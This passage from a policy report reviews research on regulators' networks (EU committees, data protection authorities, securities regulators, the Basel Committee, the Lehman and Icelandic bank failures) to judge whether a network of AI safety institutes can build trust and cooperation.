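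Self-interest mattered more when the question affected people's jobs. Hooghe asked whether the Commission should be free from national influence, which at the time included informal national quotas for top posts. In the first survey, officials in departments that relied on soft tools such as benchmarking and peer pressure scored 1.5 points lower than their colleagues on support for this freedom, after controls. Hooghe had expected this because their careers depended more on cooperating with the member states. Officials from countries with strong networks of compatriots in Brussels also scored lower, and years of service made no clear difference. By the second survey, both effects had disappeared. Between the surveys, the whole Commission had resigned over allegations of fraud and nepotism, and the new one had changed the rules on promotion. Hooghe had also changed the questions, so the new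 rules may not be the whole explanation.

AI institutes have even less opportunity to change their staff's loyalties. The Network doesn't hire or promote anyone, so staff careers depend on national employers and on the companies they may work for next. The oldest institutes are only about three years old. Even at the faster rate that Hooghe found among young recruits, an official would move less than a quarter of a point in three years.

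### National officials in EU committees

Staff of the AI institutes have more in common with national civil servants who attend EU meetings and then return to their ministries. In *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe*, Beyers studied the working parties of the Council of the EU, where officials from every member state negotiate laws before their ministers adopt them. His main sample was 123 officials from the twelve member states of 1993, and most of them did this work full-time. He compared them with an overlapping sample of 95 Belgians, of whom 30 worked on EU affairs full-time and 65 attended only occasionally alongside a job at home. The officials rated nine statements about how they should act, on a scale from 1 to 6. Five statements described a supranational role, such as developing a common policy, and four an intergovernmental one, such as defending the national position.

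If contact changes loyalties, the officials who spent the most time in these groups should have leaned furthest towards the supranational role. Beyers found no consistent pattern of this kind, though a few results pointed that way. For example, Belgians who had started before 1986 saw their role as less intergovernmental than later arrivals did. But the Belgians who tended to combine the supranational and intergovernmental roles were those who spent under half their time in the groups. Among them, the correlation between the two scales was 0.48.

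Officials' home countries made more difference. Officials from the EU's founding states were the most supranational, followed by those from Spain, Portugal and Greece, and then by those from Britain, Ireland and Denmark. Length of membership can't explain this order, because Britain, Ireland and Denmark joined years before the southern countries. Officials' views also matched those of the elites in their home countries. Belgian officials who thought poorly of how their government coordinated its policy took a more supranational view of their role, particularly if they had little experience of EU work. One said that Belgian negotiators usually had no detailed instructions. Beyers and Trondal (2004), who compared Belgian and Swedish officials, also concluded that domestic institutions do much to shape how officials see their role.

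Beyers also asked how people had come to do this work. Of the Belgian part-timers, 72% gave reasons unrelated to interest or merit, such as having been available when nobody else wanted the task, compared with 50% of the Belgian full-timers. The full-timers had therefore chosen EU work more often, which should have made them look more European even if the meetings had no effect. But more of them also had ties to political parties and ministers' private offices, and governments may have picked them for their loyalty. If these two kinds of selection offset each other, they could have hidden a modest effect of contact. Beyers interviewed people only once, so he could not rule this out.

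Trondal (2000), in *Multiple Institutional Embeddedness in Europe*, used 160 questionnaires and 47 interviews to study Danish, Norwegian and Swedish officials. He argued that the Commission's expert committees weaken the foreign ministry's role in coordinating a country's position, while Council working parties strengthen it. Meetings of AI testers are more like the expert committees, so a foreign ministry may have less control over what its country's testers say there.

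Lewis (2005), in *The Janus Face of Brussels*, reached a more favourable conclusion about contact. He studied the Committee of Permanent Representatives (COREPER), where member states' EU ambassadors and their deputies prepare ministers' decisions. Its members meet every week, cover a huge range of subjects and stay for five years on average. They can speak frankly because the meetings are confidential and exclude experts from the national capitals. Lewis conducted 118 interviews between 1996 and 2003, mostly with committee members, their advisers and specialists.

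Lewis looked for behaviour that self-interest alone would not explain, such as ambassadors dropping a demand they had failed to justify when they could have used a veto, rather than measuring attitudes on a scale. His main case was a 1994 directive that allowed about 5.3 million EU citizens to vote and stand in local elections in the member state where they lived. It required unanimity, and almost half of the ambassadors had instructions to seek special treatment for their country. Luxembourg obtained an exemption because citizens of other EU countries made up about 30% of its electorate. Denmark wanted such residents to wait three years before they could vote, as other foreigners there had to. The other ambassadors objected that Danes had no waiting period, and Denmark gave way. Ministers formally adopted the directive twelve days after the committee agreed on it.

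To test whether the committee changed its members or attracted people already inclined to cooperate, Lewis asked members about their early days, included newcomers and people from new member states, and interviewed some members again years later. Newcomers from different backgrounds gave similar accounts. Some had first seen their colleagues as opponents, and many later learned that they achieved little by just defending their instructions. Self-selection is a poor explanation for this change, because people who arrive expecting opponents are hardly enthusiasts for cooperation. Still, this evidence depends on what diplomats remember and are willing to admit about their motives.

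Self-interest is harder to rule out. Ambassadors who will meet again next week have good reason to save their goodwill for something more important, and the Maastricht Treaty required agreement on local voting rights by the end of 1994. Lewis uses three mechanisms from Jeffrey Checkel's *International institutions and socialization in Europe*: strategic calculation, role playing (doing what the group expects) and normative suasion (coming to believe that those expectations are right). He finds signs of all three and admits that they are often difficult to tell apart.

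The ambassadors described themselves as still loyal to their own governments, but also loyal to the task of reaching agreement. A German ambassador joked that people at home called him the "permanent traitor", which in German sounds much like "permanent representative".

This makes Lewis's findings easier to reconcile with those of Hooghe and Beyers, who mostly asked officials what they believed about the EU and their own role in it, while Lewis studied how officials negotiated. An official can remain loyal to a national government and still become a more reliable negotiating partner who explains the real difficulty and stops defending a position that has no support. That would help the AI institutes even if their staff never put the Network before their own countries. But the Network is likely to affect its members' conduct much less than COREPER does, because they lack COREPER's crowded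 weekly agenda and do not settle laws that bind their states.

### Regulators drawn into EU rule-making

In the EU, companies need uniform rules across the single market, but most formal powers to regulate them remain national. Eberlein and Grande (2005) describe this as a dilemma for EU regulatory policy. Networks of national regulators are one way to deal with it, since the regulators can agree on a common approach and apply it with their existing powers.

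Eberlein and Newman (2008), in *Escaping the International Governance Dilemma*, examine a hybrid they call an incorporated network. National governments first give their regulators powers of their own, and the EU then gives those regulators a collective role in making its rules. These networks work with formal international institutions, whereas many earlier writers had presented networks as an alternative to them.

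Abraham Newman's *Building Transnational Civil Liberties* (2008) describes how such a network developed in data protection. France, West Germany and several other countries had created data protection authorities by the end of the 1970s, and the officials who ran them came to know each other well. They wanted common European rules, but the European Commission, powerful member states and industry resisted.

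Besides lobbying, some of the authorities could stop companies from sending personal data abroad. In 1989 the French authority would not let Fiat's French subsidiary transfer staff records to Italy, which had no data protection law, until the parent company promised by contract to respect French standards. More decisions like this would have obstructed the single market that the Commission was trying to complete. The Commission proposed a directive in 1990, and the EU adopted it in 1995. The directive brought the national authorities together in a permanent working party that advised the Commission.

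Newman attributes the authorities' success to their expertise, their contacts with each other and the legal powers their governments had delegated to them. The contacts helped them coordinate, but the authorities would have achieved much less without the power to block a transfer. The history also shows that officials can cooperate in this way against the wishes of their own governments.

The network later gained power over its own members. Since the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, a board of the national authorities has been able to settle disputes between them with binding decisions. In 2023 the Irish authority planned to order Meta, the owner of Facebook, to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but not to fine it. The board told the Irish authority to add a fine, which came to €1.2 billion. Regulators in this network do not have to rely on trust alone,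 because they can object if another regulator is too lenient, and the board can overrule it.

### The AI Office among testers and advisers

The AI Office is the Network's closest equivalent to a data protection authority. Under the AI Act, it can test general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and demand documents from their providers. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers formally belong to the Commission as a whole, so the AI Office's staff can prepare a case against a company but can't promise a foreign partner a particular outcome.

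Companies may be more guarded with a tester that can help punish them. CFG warned in 2024 that the AI Office's two roles could make it hard to build trust with AI companies. The problem could spread to other members of the Network. Suppose a developer lets the British institute test an unreleased model, and the institute finds a flaw that may breach EU law. If the developer thinks the institute might tell the AI Office, it has a reason to show the institute less next time. The institute, which depends on voluntary access, then has a reason to keep the AI Office out of its most sensitive discussions. The AI Office can't solve this by promising discretion, because an enforcement body can hardly agree to ignore evidence of a breach.

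*AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that the AI Office has legal guarantees of access to models, which other institutes often lack. According to the article, such differences can make sharing data harder, especially when an institute's mandate is mainly national security. American officials, for example, might hesitate to share a finding about cyberweapons with an office whose legal task is to regulate a commercial market.

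A finding has little effect if nobody can act on it. If testers in Japan and Singapore find that a model's safeguards are easy to defeat, they can tell the developer and publish a warning. But the EU's AI Office could open a case, repeat the test with its own access to the model, and ask the Commission to order a correction. Other institutes would then have a stronger reason to share what they know. Companies might also become more willing to work with institutes that only advise, such as Britain's, because they would rather learn about a flaw from one of them than from an EU investigation.

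Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the institutes share. A method for scoring tests contains no company secrets, so the AI Office's powers are no reason to withhold it, and published findings are already available to everyone. The objection to sharing is strongest for confidential findings about a named model, which could also lead to the most useful enforcement. The data protection authorities had less difficulty with this because each could enforce the law at home. In the Network, the AI Office would gain evidence for its cases, while the other members would risk losing their access to models.

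CFG suggested in 2024 that the AI Office should focus on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new, more scientific body. It argued that the office's structure made it slow as a safety institute. More than 104 days after its launch, the office still had no chief scientist or head of its safety unit, whereas the American institute had hired a head of AI safety within 74 days. A separate European testing body might find it easier to hire scientists and to talk frankly with partners abroad. But companies would trust it more only if the law prevented it from passing their confidential information to the enforcers, and then its findings would no longer have legal consequences.

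## Statistical studies of regulators' networks

A network could change what agencies do without changing their officials' loyalties. Researchers can look for this effect in public records, such as the year a country passed a law or the number of cases a regulator brought, without asking anyone about motives. Most of these studies concern securities regulators, the agencies that police stock markets. These regulators have signed hundreds of dated agreements with each other, and many have legal powers that most AI institutes lack.

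### The range of networks

The OECD defines transgovernmental networks much as political scientists do, but stresses that their ties grow out of frequent contact rather than formal negotiation. In an OECD study, *The contribution of trans-governmental networks of regulators to international regulatory co-operation*, Abbott, Kauffmann and Lee (2018) compared the fields, members, structures, activities and regulatory powers of 144 such networks and put the results in a database.

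The networks vary widely in size. The insurance supervisors' association represents about 190 jurisdictions and the consumer protection network 40 countries, while the forum for medical device regulators started with seven members, including China and the United States. One stated aim of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, whose members inspect medicine factories, is to maintain "mutual confidence" between them.

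The OECD doubts that anyone could easily list every network, so the 144 are neither a census nor a random sample. Nobody can therefore say what share of all networks change their members' conduct. The networks that statisticians have studied are also unusual. Maggetti and Gilardi (2011), in *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks*, chose the European securities committee because it had more formal powers than most and published more about itself. They warned that their results probably show the most that such networks achieve.

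### Obtaining evidence through a memorandum

When someone uses a foreign bank account to buy a large number of an American company's shares just before it announces a takeover, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may suspect insider trading, which is trading on information that the public doesn't have. The SEC can't make the foreign bank name the account's owner, but the regulator in the bank's country may be able to. If the two regulators have a memorandum of understanding, the SEC sends a named contact a request explaining what it needs and why. The foreign regulator uses its own powers to get the bank's records or question a witness, and passes on the results with conditions on their use.

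According to van der Heijden, in *Agencies without borders*, a typical memorandum sets out this procedure and the kinds of information it covers. It also calls on each side to report signs that someone has broken the other's laws. The side that sends information risks the recipient leaking it or using it for another purpose, such as prosecuting political opponents. The side that asks may get an answer that is incomplete or comes too late.

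A regulator may be unable to help a foreign counterpart even if it is willing. Silvers (2018), in *The Effects of Cross-Border Cooperation on Enforcement and Earnings Attributes*, lists the usual obstacles. Secrecy laws may protect bank records. Some countries help only if the suspected conduct is also illegal at home, or if their own regulator has an interest in the case. Others have never given their regulator the power to collect this kind of evidence.

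In 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a voluntary worldwide network of securities regulators, introduced a multilateral memorandum to try to remove obstacles to cooperation between them. Before a regulator can sign, IOSCO checks that it has the competence and legal authority to comply. A signatory may not refuse a request because the conduct is legal in its own country, because it has no interest in the case, or because of local confidentiality rules. The memorandum gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) better access to auditors' working papers, bank and telephone records and witness testimony, and can help it get assets frozen abroad. The memorandum isn't legally binding, but 109 regulators have signed it, and *Network relationships and standard adoption* (van der Heijden and Schalk, 2020) notes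 that reports of non-compliance have been relatively rare.

Silvers tested whether these documents affected the SEC's enforcement against foreign companies listed in the United States. Countries joined the multilateral memorandum in different years, so he could compare companies from countries that had just joined with companies from countries that had not. As an invented example, suppose the SEC acts against 1 in 100 companies from one country each year before that country joins and 3 in 100 afterwards. Over the same years, the rate for a country outside the memorandum rises from 1 to 1.5 in 100. The estimated effect is then (3 − 1) − (1.5 − 1) = 1.5 cases per 100 companies a year, because the first country's rate would probably have risen by 0.5 anyway.

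The SEC's bilateral memoranda made no discernible difference to the probability of enforcement. After a country joined the multilateral memorandum, the probability rose sharply for its companies, and the increases tracked which countries joined and when. The companies also reported losses sooner, and their accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

This is the best evidence in the field that a non-binding arrangement between agencies can affect outcomes. It is less clear why the multilateral memorandum worked when the bilateral ones did not. Silvers concludes that regulators have stronger incentives to cooperate in a network than in a pair. That fits the theory of reputation, since a regulator that refuses a request may lose standing with more than a hundred others. But the multilateral memorandum also requires applicants to be screened and rules out the most common excuses for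 refusing a request, so a bilateral memorandum with the same terms might have worked just as well.

Silvers argues that the memorandum came from unusual events and had little to do with market conditions. This is plausible for its creation but less so for the year in which each country signed. A regulator that lacked the required powers had to get them before signing, so the signing date may reflect when its parliament granted them. The SEC would then receive more evidence because of the new powers, even if the two agencies trusted each other no more than before.

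Most members of the Network would fail an entry test like IOSCO's, because they can't compel a company to hand anything over. They could copy its rules on refusing requests, for example by agreeing that commercial embarrassment is no reason to withhold a finding. But they could not promise to obtain evidence on a partner's behalf, which is what the SEC gained.

### Insider-trading laws

A government can please foreign partners by passing a law that it never uses. Beny (2012) reports that 87 countries had laws against insider trading by 2000, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone for it. A study that counts only laws will therefore exaggerate the influence of regulators' networks.

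*Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence* (Bach and Newman, 2010) used data on 116 countries from 1977 to 2006 to examine regulators' direct ties to powerful regulators separately from membership in the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). Countries whose regulators had such ties were more likely to adopt insider-trading rules, while IOSCO members were more likely to enforce the rules they had adopted.

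The first finding seems to reflect the power of some regulators, most obviously the SEC. Van der Heijden notes that several scholars, including Bach and Newman, have argued that the SEC uses bilateral memoranda to exert influence. The second finding is more encouraging for supporters of networks. IOSCO can't offer access to American investors, but its members can learn from each other how to investigate a suspicious trade and prove a case. However, better technique would explain more enforcement without any change in trust. So would a government joining IOSCO because it had already decided to police its stock market more strictly.

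*The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws* (2010) offers a rival explanation that does not involve networks. It attributes the adoption and enforcement of these laws to competition for foreign capital and to elections. Governments were more likely to act when they faced such competition and when electoral rules made it easy for voters to punish them for a weak economy. The stronger one of these pressures was, the less the other mattered. A government that wants foreign investors also has good reason to seek a memorandum with the SEC, so the desire for capital could lead to both the memorandum and the law.

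These results are compatible with those of Silvers, although Bach and Newman studied what other countries did with their own laws, while Silvers studied what the SEC did with evidence from abroad. In both cases, the multilateral forum is the one linked to enforcement. Neither study measured whether a regulator kept a promise it had reason to break.

### Influence through partners

Van der Heijden and Schalk object that most earlier work considers only whether an agency belongs to a network. Members differ in how many partners they have and who those partners are, and both change over time. The usual statistical models, which estimate the chance that a country adopts a rule in a given year, typically hold the network fixed.

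One study followed 109 securities regulators from 2002 to 2015 to separate the effects of peer influence and power on when they signed IOSCO's multilateral memorandum. Portugal's regulator, for example, signed in 2002 and Argentina's in 2014. If regulators learn from their peers or feel pressure to conform, those with a larger share of partners who have signed should sign sooner. If powerful regulators drive the process, the centrality of those partners in the network should matter more than their number.

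In the model, regulators' agreements and signatures evolve together. At each small step, one regulator can make a change, and its choice depends on its current partners and its own characteristics. A computer simulates this process many times, adjusting the weights on these factors until the simulated history resembles the real one. This helps separate influence, where partners make a regulator more likely to sign, from selection, where regulators that are likely to sign choose each other as partners.

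Van der Heijden and Schalk found that adoption of IOSCO's memorandum was contagious among connected regulators. This is some evidence for peer influence, but contagion has more than one possible cause. A regulator may copy its partners to protect its reputation, or it may learn from them how to meet IOSCO's conditions. The memorandum also becomes more useful as more regulators sign it, because each signatory is another source of evidence. Van der Heijden and Schalk chose the memorandum as a case where network effects were especially likely, since signing it requires less of a country than, say, adopting a rule on how much capital its banks must hold.

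### Central and peripheral regulators in Europe

If contact with other regulators changes how a regulator behaves, those that spend the most time in a network's committees should change most. Maggetti and Gilardi tested this on the Committee of European Securities Regulators for the period 2001 to 2010. They measured a regulator's centrality by adding up the years it had served alongside each of the others in the committee, its board, and its permanent and working groups. They then compared centrality with adoption of a voluntary 2003 standard on how national authorities should enforce accounting rules, counting a regulator as having adopted the standard once it was compulsory in its country.

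Among the 29 regulators, the more central ones had adopted more of the standard by 2006. A model that contained only the number of national bodies involved in enforcement accounted for 12% of the variation in adoption, and centrality raised this to 24%. But most of the others caught up. In the authors' estimate,

increase in adoption from 2006 to 2010 = 0.70 − 0.65 × adoption in 2006,

where 0 means none of the standard and 1 means all of it. A country that had adopted nothing by 2006 would be at 0.70 four years later, and one that had started at 0.5 would be at about 0.88. Centrality therefore went with the speed of adoption more than with its final level. Some of this catching up is automatic, since a country that has already adopted everything has nothing left to add.

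The link between centrality and speed of adoption is also weaker than it looks, because the model of adoption left out the length of a country's EU membership and the size of its financial industry, which together accounted for 78% of the variation in centrality. A country that joined the EU in 2004 had little time to accumulate shared years on committees, and probably less time to adopt the standard. Newcomers would then appear less central and slower even if committee work had no influence on adoption.

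The study contains some evidence that countries which did not already agree with the standards adopted them too. The best performers across three standards and a set of guidelines included Greece and Cyprus, whose rules had been among the furthest from them, as well as Britain and Ireland, whose rules were already close. Three-quarters of the national regulators told the committee in a survey that the network's influence on their rules was quite high or very high.

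Later work on Europe suggests that a network's procedures affect how many voluntary rules its members adopt. Maggetti and Gilardi (2014), in *Network governance and the domestic adoption of soft rules*, compared the four main European regulatory networks, which cover fields such as finance, energy and telecommunications. Members eventually adopted more of the rules when the network monitored them and published the results. They adopted rules sooner in fields where countries depend heavily on each other. Among energy regulators, *The Politics of Network Governance in Europe* found only that centrality "might have a small positive effect".

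The effect of monitoring fits the theory of repeated dealing, in which a breach harms the party that commits it only if somebody notices. The AI institutes could also use monitoring at little expense. If the Network published a yearly table of which members had followed its testing guidance, members would have a reputation to protect, at least on that subject. The table would not cover confidential findings, which outsiders cannot check.

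### Selection into networks

A network can look effective because of who joins it. Suppose that 40 of 100 regulators already want stricter rules, and that 30 of them join a network, along with 15 of the other 60. Later, 80% of the regulators that wanted stricter rules adopt a new standard, as do 20% of the others, whether or not they joined. The adoption rate is then 60% among members and about 31% among non-members, even though joining had no effect.

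| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Keen regulators | 30, of whom 24 adopt | 10, of whom 8 adopt |
| Other regulators | 15, of whom 3 adopt | 45, of whom 9 adopt |
| Share that adopts | 27 of 45 (60%) | 17 of 55 (31%) |

Members adopt the standard almost twice as often, although the network has done nothing. A researcher who knew which regulators were keen could compare equally keen ones and would find no effect. Usually nobody has recorded how keen each regulator was, so the researcher has to use substitutes such as a country's income or market size.

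Bach and Newman (2014), in *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation*, argue that the question of who joins a network comes logically before that of what it does, and they look for the answer in domestic politics. One domestic factor is an agency's independence from its government. Van der Heijden and Schalk cite this study when they say that independence makes it easier for regulators to form ties abroad, and IOSCO also requires independence of regulators that sign its multilateral memorandum. An independent regulator is thus more likely both to be well connected and to adopt the standard.

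Van der Heijden studied selection directly by asking which securities regulators sign bilateral memoranda with each other. The number of these agreements rose from 242 in 1999 to 851 in 2017. The 143 regulators in 2017 could have formed 10,153 pairs, but only about 8% of those pairs had signed a memorandum, so the regulators had chosen their partners.

Similarity partly explained which regulators signed memoranda with each other. A shared administrative tradition multiplied the odds of a memorandum by 1.9 before 2008 and by 2.1 afterwards, though van der Heijden warns against reading such figures too exactly. In the earlier period, similar national income and an existing trade agreement also made a memorandum more likely. Similar regulators probably find each other easier to predict from the start, so good relations after they sign are weak evidence that the memorandum helped.

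The other strong pattern was that two regulators were more likely to sign an agreement if they already had a partner in common. The first shared partner made the most difference, and each further one added less. Van der Heijden takes this as a sign that partners pass on information about who is reliable, because the first reference is more informative than the seventh. This is close to how reputation is supposed to work in a network. Regulators with many existing agreements were not more attractive as partners, so general prestige seems to matter little.

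The data show when two regulators signed a memorandum, but not when it lapsed or whether either side used it, which limits what can be inferred from them about trust. Van der Heijden also says that only interviews could establish why agencies made their choices.

Selection was also strong in the AI institutes' Network, since most members were already close partners. The ten members form only 45 pairs, and because all ten joined at once, researchers cannot repeat Silvers's comparison of early and late joiners. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement but stayed outside the Network, so they can be compared with the members that signed it. However, two countries are too few for statistical analysis, and both are indirectly represented in the Network through the EU.

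### Data that could separate trust from other causes

If the institutes' testing methods grow more alike over the next few years, trust would be one of several possible causes, and each cause should leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | Evidence for the AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Members grant more requests that cost them something, and take fewer precautions when they share | Nothing in the founding texts obliges members to record requests or refusals |
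| Power | Other members move towards the strongest member's methods, while it hardly moves | NIST's publication and the Network's guidance of July 2026, which builds on it |
| Prior agreement | Members' methods were already similar before the Network first met | The few methods that institutes had published by November 2024 |
| Practical usefulness | Methods converge fastest where members need to compare results, even between institutes with little other contact | Published methods and reports of joint tests |

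Researchers can therefore use the public record to roughly test every explanation except trust. Coded data on what each institute does in joint tests add some evidence, but they cover only the shared work that the institutes chose to make public.

A log of requests would help most. IOSCO counts the requests that regulators make under its multilateral memorandum each year, which at least shows that they use it. The AI institutes could keep a confidential log of how sensitive each request was, whether the partner granted it, how long it took, and whether a refusal came from the institute, a company or a minister. They could publish yearly totals without revealing any finding.

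Predictability is easier to measure, but none of these studies measured it. Staff could write down how likely they think a partner is to grant each request, then check their forecasts against what the partner did. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the partner granted the request and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, while forecasting 0.8 for each of ten requests, eight of which are granted, gives 0.16. If staff who had worked with a partner for two years forecast no better than colleagues who had only read its published documents, the contact would have done little for predictability.

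## Case histories of bank and competition regulators

Histories of particular crises can sometimes show whether a regulator kept to an arrangement when it had reason to break it, which counts of laws and signatures can't, because official inquiries later publish what officials told each other and when. Some of the fullest records concern bank supervisors and competition authorities, which review mergers. Both have legal powers that most AI institutes lack, so if contact between regulators did little for their cooperation under strain, there is little reason to expect it to do much more for the institutes.

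### Herstatt and the division of supervisory duties

On 26 June 1974, the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. They closed it at 16:30, when it was 10:30 in New York. Other banks had already paid Herstatt Deutschmarks in Frankfurt that day and never received the dollars they were due in New York. The episode gave rise to the term "Herstatt risk", as *The Basel Committee, Basel I and Basel II* (2007) recounts. The closing time suited German banks, and apparently nobody was responsible for considering its effect on American banks.

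At the end of 1974, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a club of rich industrial countries, founded what became the Basel Committee. It is hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the committee first met in February 1975 and has met three or four times a year since. Its first chairman, George Blunden of the Bank of England, thought it far-fetched to harmonise the members' systems of supervision. He wanted members to learn from each other and improve their own systems.

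Verdier (2013) argues in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation* that this informality was partly an accident of history. The governments that designed the postwar economic order expected little private money to cross borders, so they created no organisation to regulate it. When it started to flow in the 1970s, the regulators who had to respond often didn't know each other and had no authority to bind their states, so they set up an informal network.

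The committee's first product, the Concordat of 1975, divided the supervision of banks with offices abroad. A foreign branch is part of the parent bank, whereas a subsidiary is a separate company with its own capital. The Concordat made the parent's home country mainly responsible for monitoring the solvency of the bank and its branches. It did not settle who would lend to a failing bank, compensate its depositors, or wind it up.

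The collapse of the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano in 1982 tested the Basel Committee's Concordat. The Italian authorities protected depositors at the parent bank but refused to cover the debts of its Luxembourg subsidiary, which Luxembourg regarded as a holding company and had not supervised as a bank. The committee revised the Concordat the next year. In 1991, regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had spread its business across so many jurisdictions that no one supervised all of it. The committee issued stricter minimum standards in 1992. After each failure the members closed a gap in supervision, which helped all of them, but they still left the costs of the next failure to whichever country couldn't avoid them.

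### The capital accord of 1988

A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. More capital makes a bank safer but usually more expensive to run. Suppose shareholders want a 15% return and depositors 5%, whatever the mix of capital and deposits. A bank that funds loans of 100 with 4 of capital and 96 of deposits pays 0.60 + 4.80 = 5.40 a year. With 8 of capital and 92 of deposits, it pays 1.20 + 4.60 = 5.80, so it has to charge its borrowers more.

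Bank capital rules became a matter of international politics in the 1980s. The Latin American debt crisis early in the decade left many American and British banks short of capital. Regulators in both countries wanted to raise capital requirements but worried that foreign competitors would take their banks' business. Japanese banks, which operated with little capital, won over a third of international lending during the decade.

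The Basel Committee's members agreed early that capital should depend on how risky a bank's assets were, but they made slow progress towards a common minimum. In January 1987, the American and British regulators announced their own capital accord. Since these two countries controlled access to New York and London, other governments had to consider what would happen to banks that didn't meet the new standard. Japan reached an agreement with them within the year. The committee published a draft for all its members in December 1987, and the G10 governors approved the final version in July 1988.

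The accord required that

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%.

Each type of asset had a weight, such as 0% for rich countries' government bonds, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for loans to companies. A bank with 100 of each had risk-weighted assets of 0 + 50 + 100 = 150 and needed capital of 12, or 8% of that. Japan's banks owned many shares that had risen in value, and Japan obtained a concession that let them count 45% of the unrealised gain as secondary capital. A bank that had paid 20 for shares now worth 60 could therefore count 18.

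The political scientist Ethan Kapstein gave an influential account of the Basel Committee in *Governing the Global Economy* (1994). Bank supervisors shared a problem, because a bank failure in one country could spread to others, and they shared expertise in measuring that risk. Kapstein argued that informal cooperation let them keep control of international banks while each country remained responsible for its own. *Between Power and Purpose* (1992), an earlier article of his, stressed American and British pressure as well as expertise.

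Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the accord arose from a domestic problem facing American politicians, not from governments' desire to solve an international one. Congress had given the International Monetary Fund more money during the debt crisis, which many voters saw as a rescue of reckless banks, and in 1983 it told regulators to raise capital standards. The banks objected that this would disadvantage them. An international rule that imposed the same cost on Japanese banks could satisfy both voters and banks. Oatley and Nabors conclude that other countries agreed only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to prevent them from keeping the status quo. They call the accord redistributive because it was designed to move wealth from some countries' banks to others', and so did not have to leave every participant better off.

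The timing fits their account better. The supervisors had been meeting for seven years when the debt crisis began in 1982, yet they agreed on a number only after the two strongest financial powers had acted on their own. Friendly contact can't explain why they reached agreement in 1987 and not in 1984, but it may explain what they agreed on. The accord weighted assets by risk, as Britain and several other European countries already did, whereas American regulators had used a simple ratio of capital to total assets. If power alone had decided the matter, one would expect the United States, as the strongest member, to have exported its own method rather than adopt one already used in Europe.

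Many other countries then copied the rules. Bryce Quillin, who has studied the accord's negotiation, notes that over 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s, although nobody enforced it. Some countries adopted the rules only for show. Verdier cites Andrew Walter's research on "mock compliance" in East Asia after the 1997 financial crisis, where governments formally adopted international standards but ignored them in practice. Foreign investors and lenders could more easily see whether a country had passed the rules than whether its supervisors applied them.

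Even within the G10, banks gradually persuaded their national supervisors to apply the rules less strictly. Basel II, the revised accord of 2004, let large banks estimate risk with their own models, which gave them influence over how much capital they had to hold.

Since 2012, the committee has published reports on which members have adopted its rules, and its members have examined each other's legislation. BIS reports that many of them brought their rules closer to the standard while under review. In 2014, the reviewers graded the EU "materially non-compliant", mainly because it had reduced the capital that banks needed for some loans and derivatives. Despite this peer pressure, the EU kept the main exemptions, evidently because it gave more weight to the cost to European banks and their customers than to a bad grade.

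### Lehman Brothers

By 2008, the supervisors of the major financial centres had worked together for over thirty years. On the second weekend of September, American officials were trying to sell Lehman Brothers, a failing New York investment bank with a large London business, to the British bank Barclays. Lehman's trading partners would keep dealing with it only if Barclays guaranteed its trades at once, but British listing rules required a shareholder vote on such a guarantee, which could have taken weeks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that the British Financial Services Authority (FSA) had declined to waive the vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September.

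The FSA had a reasonable case for refusing. A waiver would have exposed a British bank, and perhaps British taxpayers, to losses that nobody could estimate, while the American government refused to provide a guarantee itself. But the refusal became clear only on the Sunday, when the Americans had no other buyer. Their whole plan depended on their British counterparts' answer, and years of contact had not enabled them to predict it.

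Lehman's cash also went places that supervisors had not planned. Every night, the bank moved its subsidiaries' spare cash to New York. According to the London subsidiary's administrators, about $8 billion went there just before the bankruptcy and did not come back. The *Turner Review* (2009), the FSA's official assessment of the crisis by its chairman, Adair Turner, concluded that the authorities of a bank's home country decide whether to rescue it and consider the national interest in doing so.

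Some of the failures occurred between agencies of the same country. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Securities and Exchange Commission had both monitored Lehman from inside the firm in 2008. They signed a memorandum on sharing information that July, but still did not tell each other everything they knew about how much of its supposed cash reserve Lehman could use. Since two agencies of one government can fail to share information even when both are working inside the same firm, it would be wrong to blame every such failure between countries on national interest.

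### The Icelandic banks

Iceland made promises, so its case is a better test of them. By the end of 2007, its three main banks had assets of roughly nine times the country's annual output. One of them, Landsbanki, took deposits over the internet from British and later Dutch savers under the name Icesave. Because it did this through branches, European rules required the Icelandic authorities to supervise its solvency and an Icelandic fund to insure the deposits.

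The 2010 report of the Special Investigation Commission, appointed by Iceland's parliament, shows that foreign central bankers had a fairly accurate picture of the danger months before Iceland's banks collapsed. In April 2008, the governor of the Bank of England, Mervyn King, turned down an Icelandic request for a credit line and offered to help shrink the country's banks instead. In May, the central banks of Denmark, Norway and Sweden each agreed to make €500 million available. In return, Icelandic ministers and central bank governors signed commitments to press the banks to shrink, among other reforms. The commission found that they did not follow through. Britain's Financial Services Authority meanwhile urged Landsbanki to move its British accounts into a subsidiary, which would have brought them under British supervision, but the bank failed before doing so.

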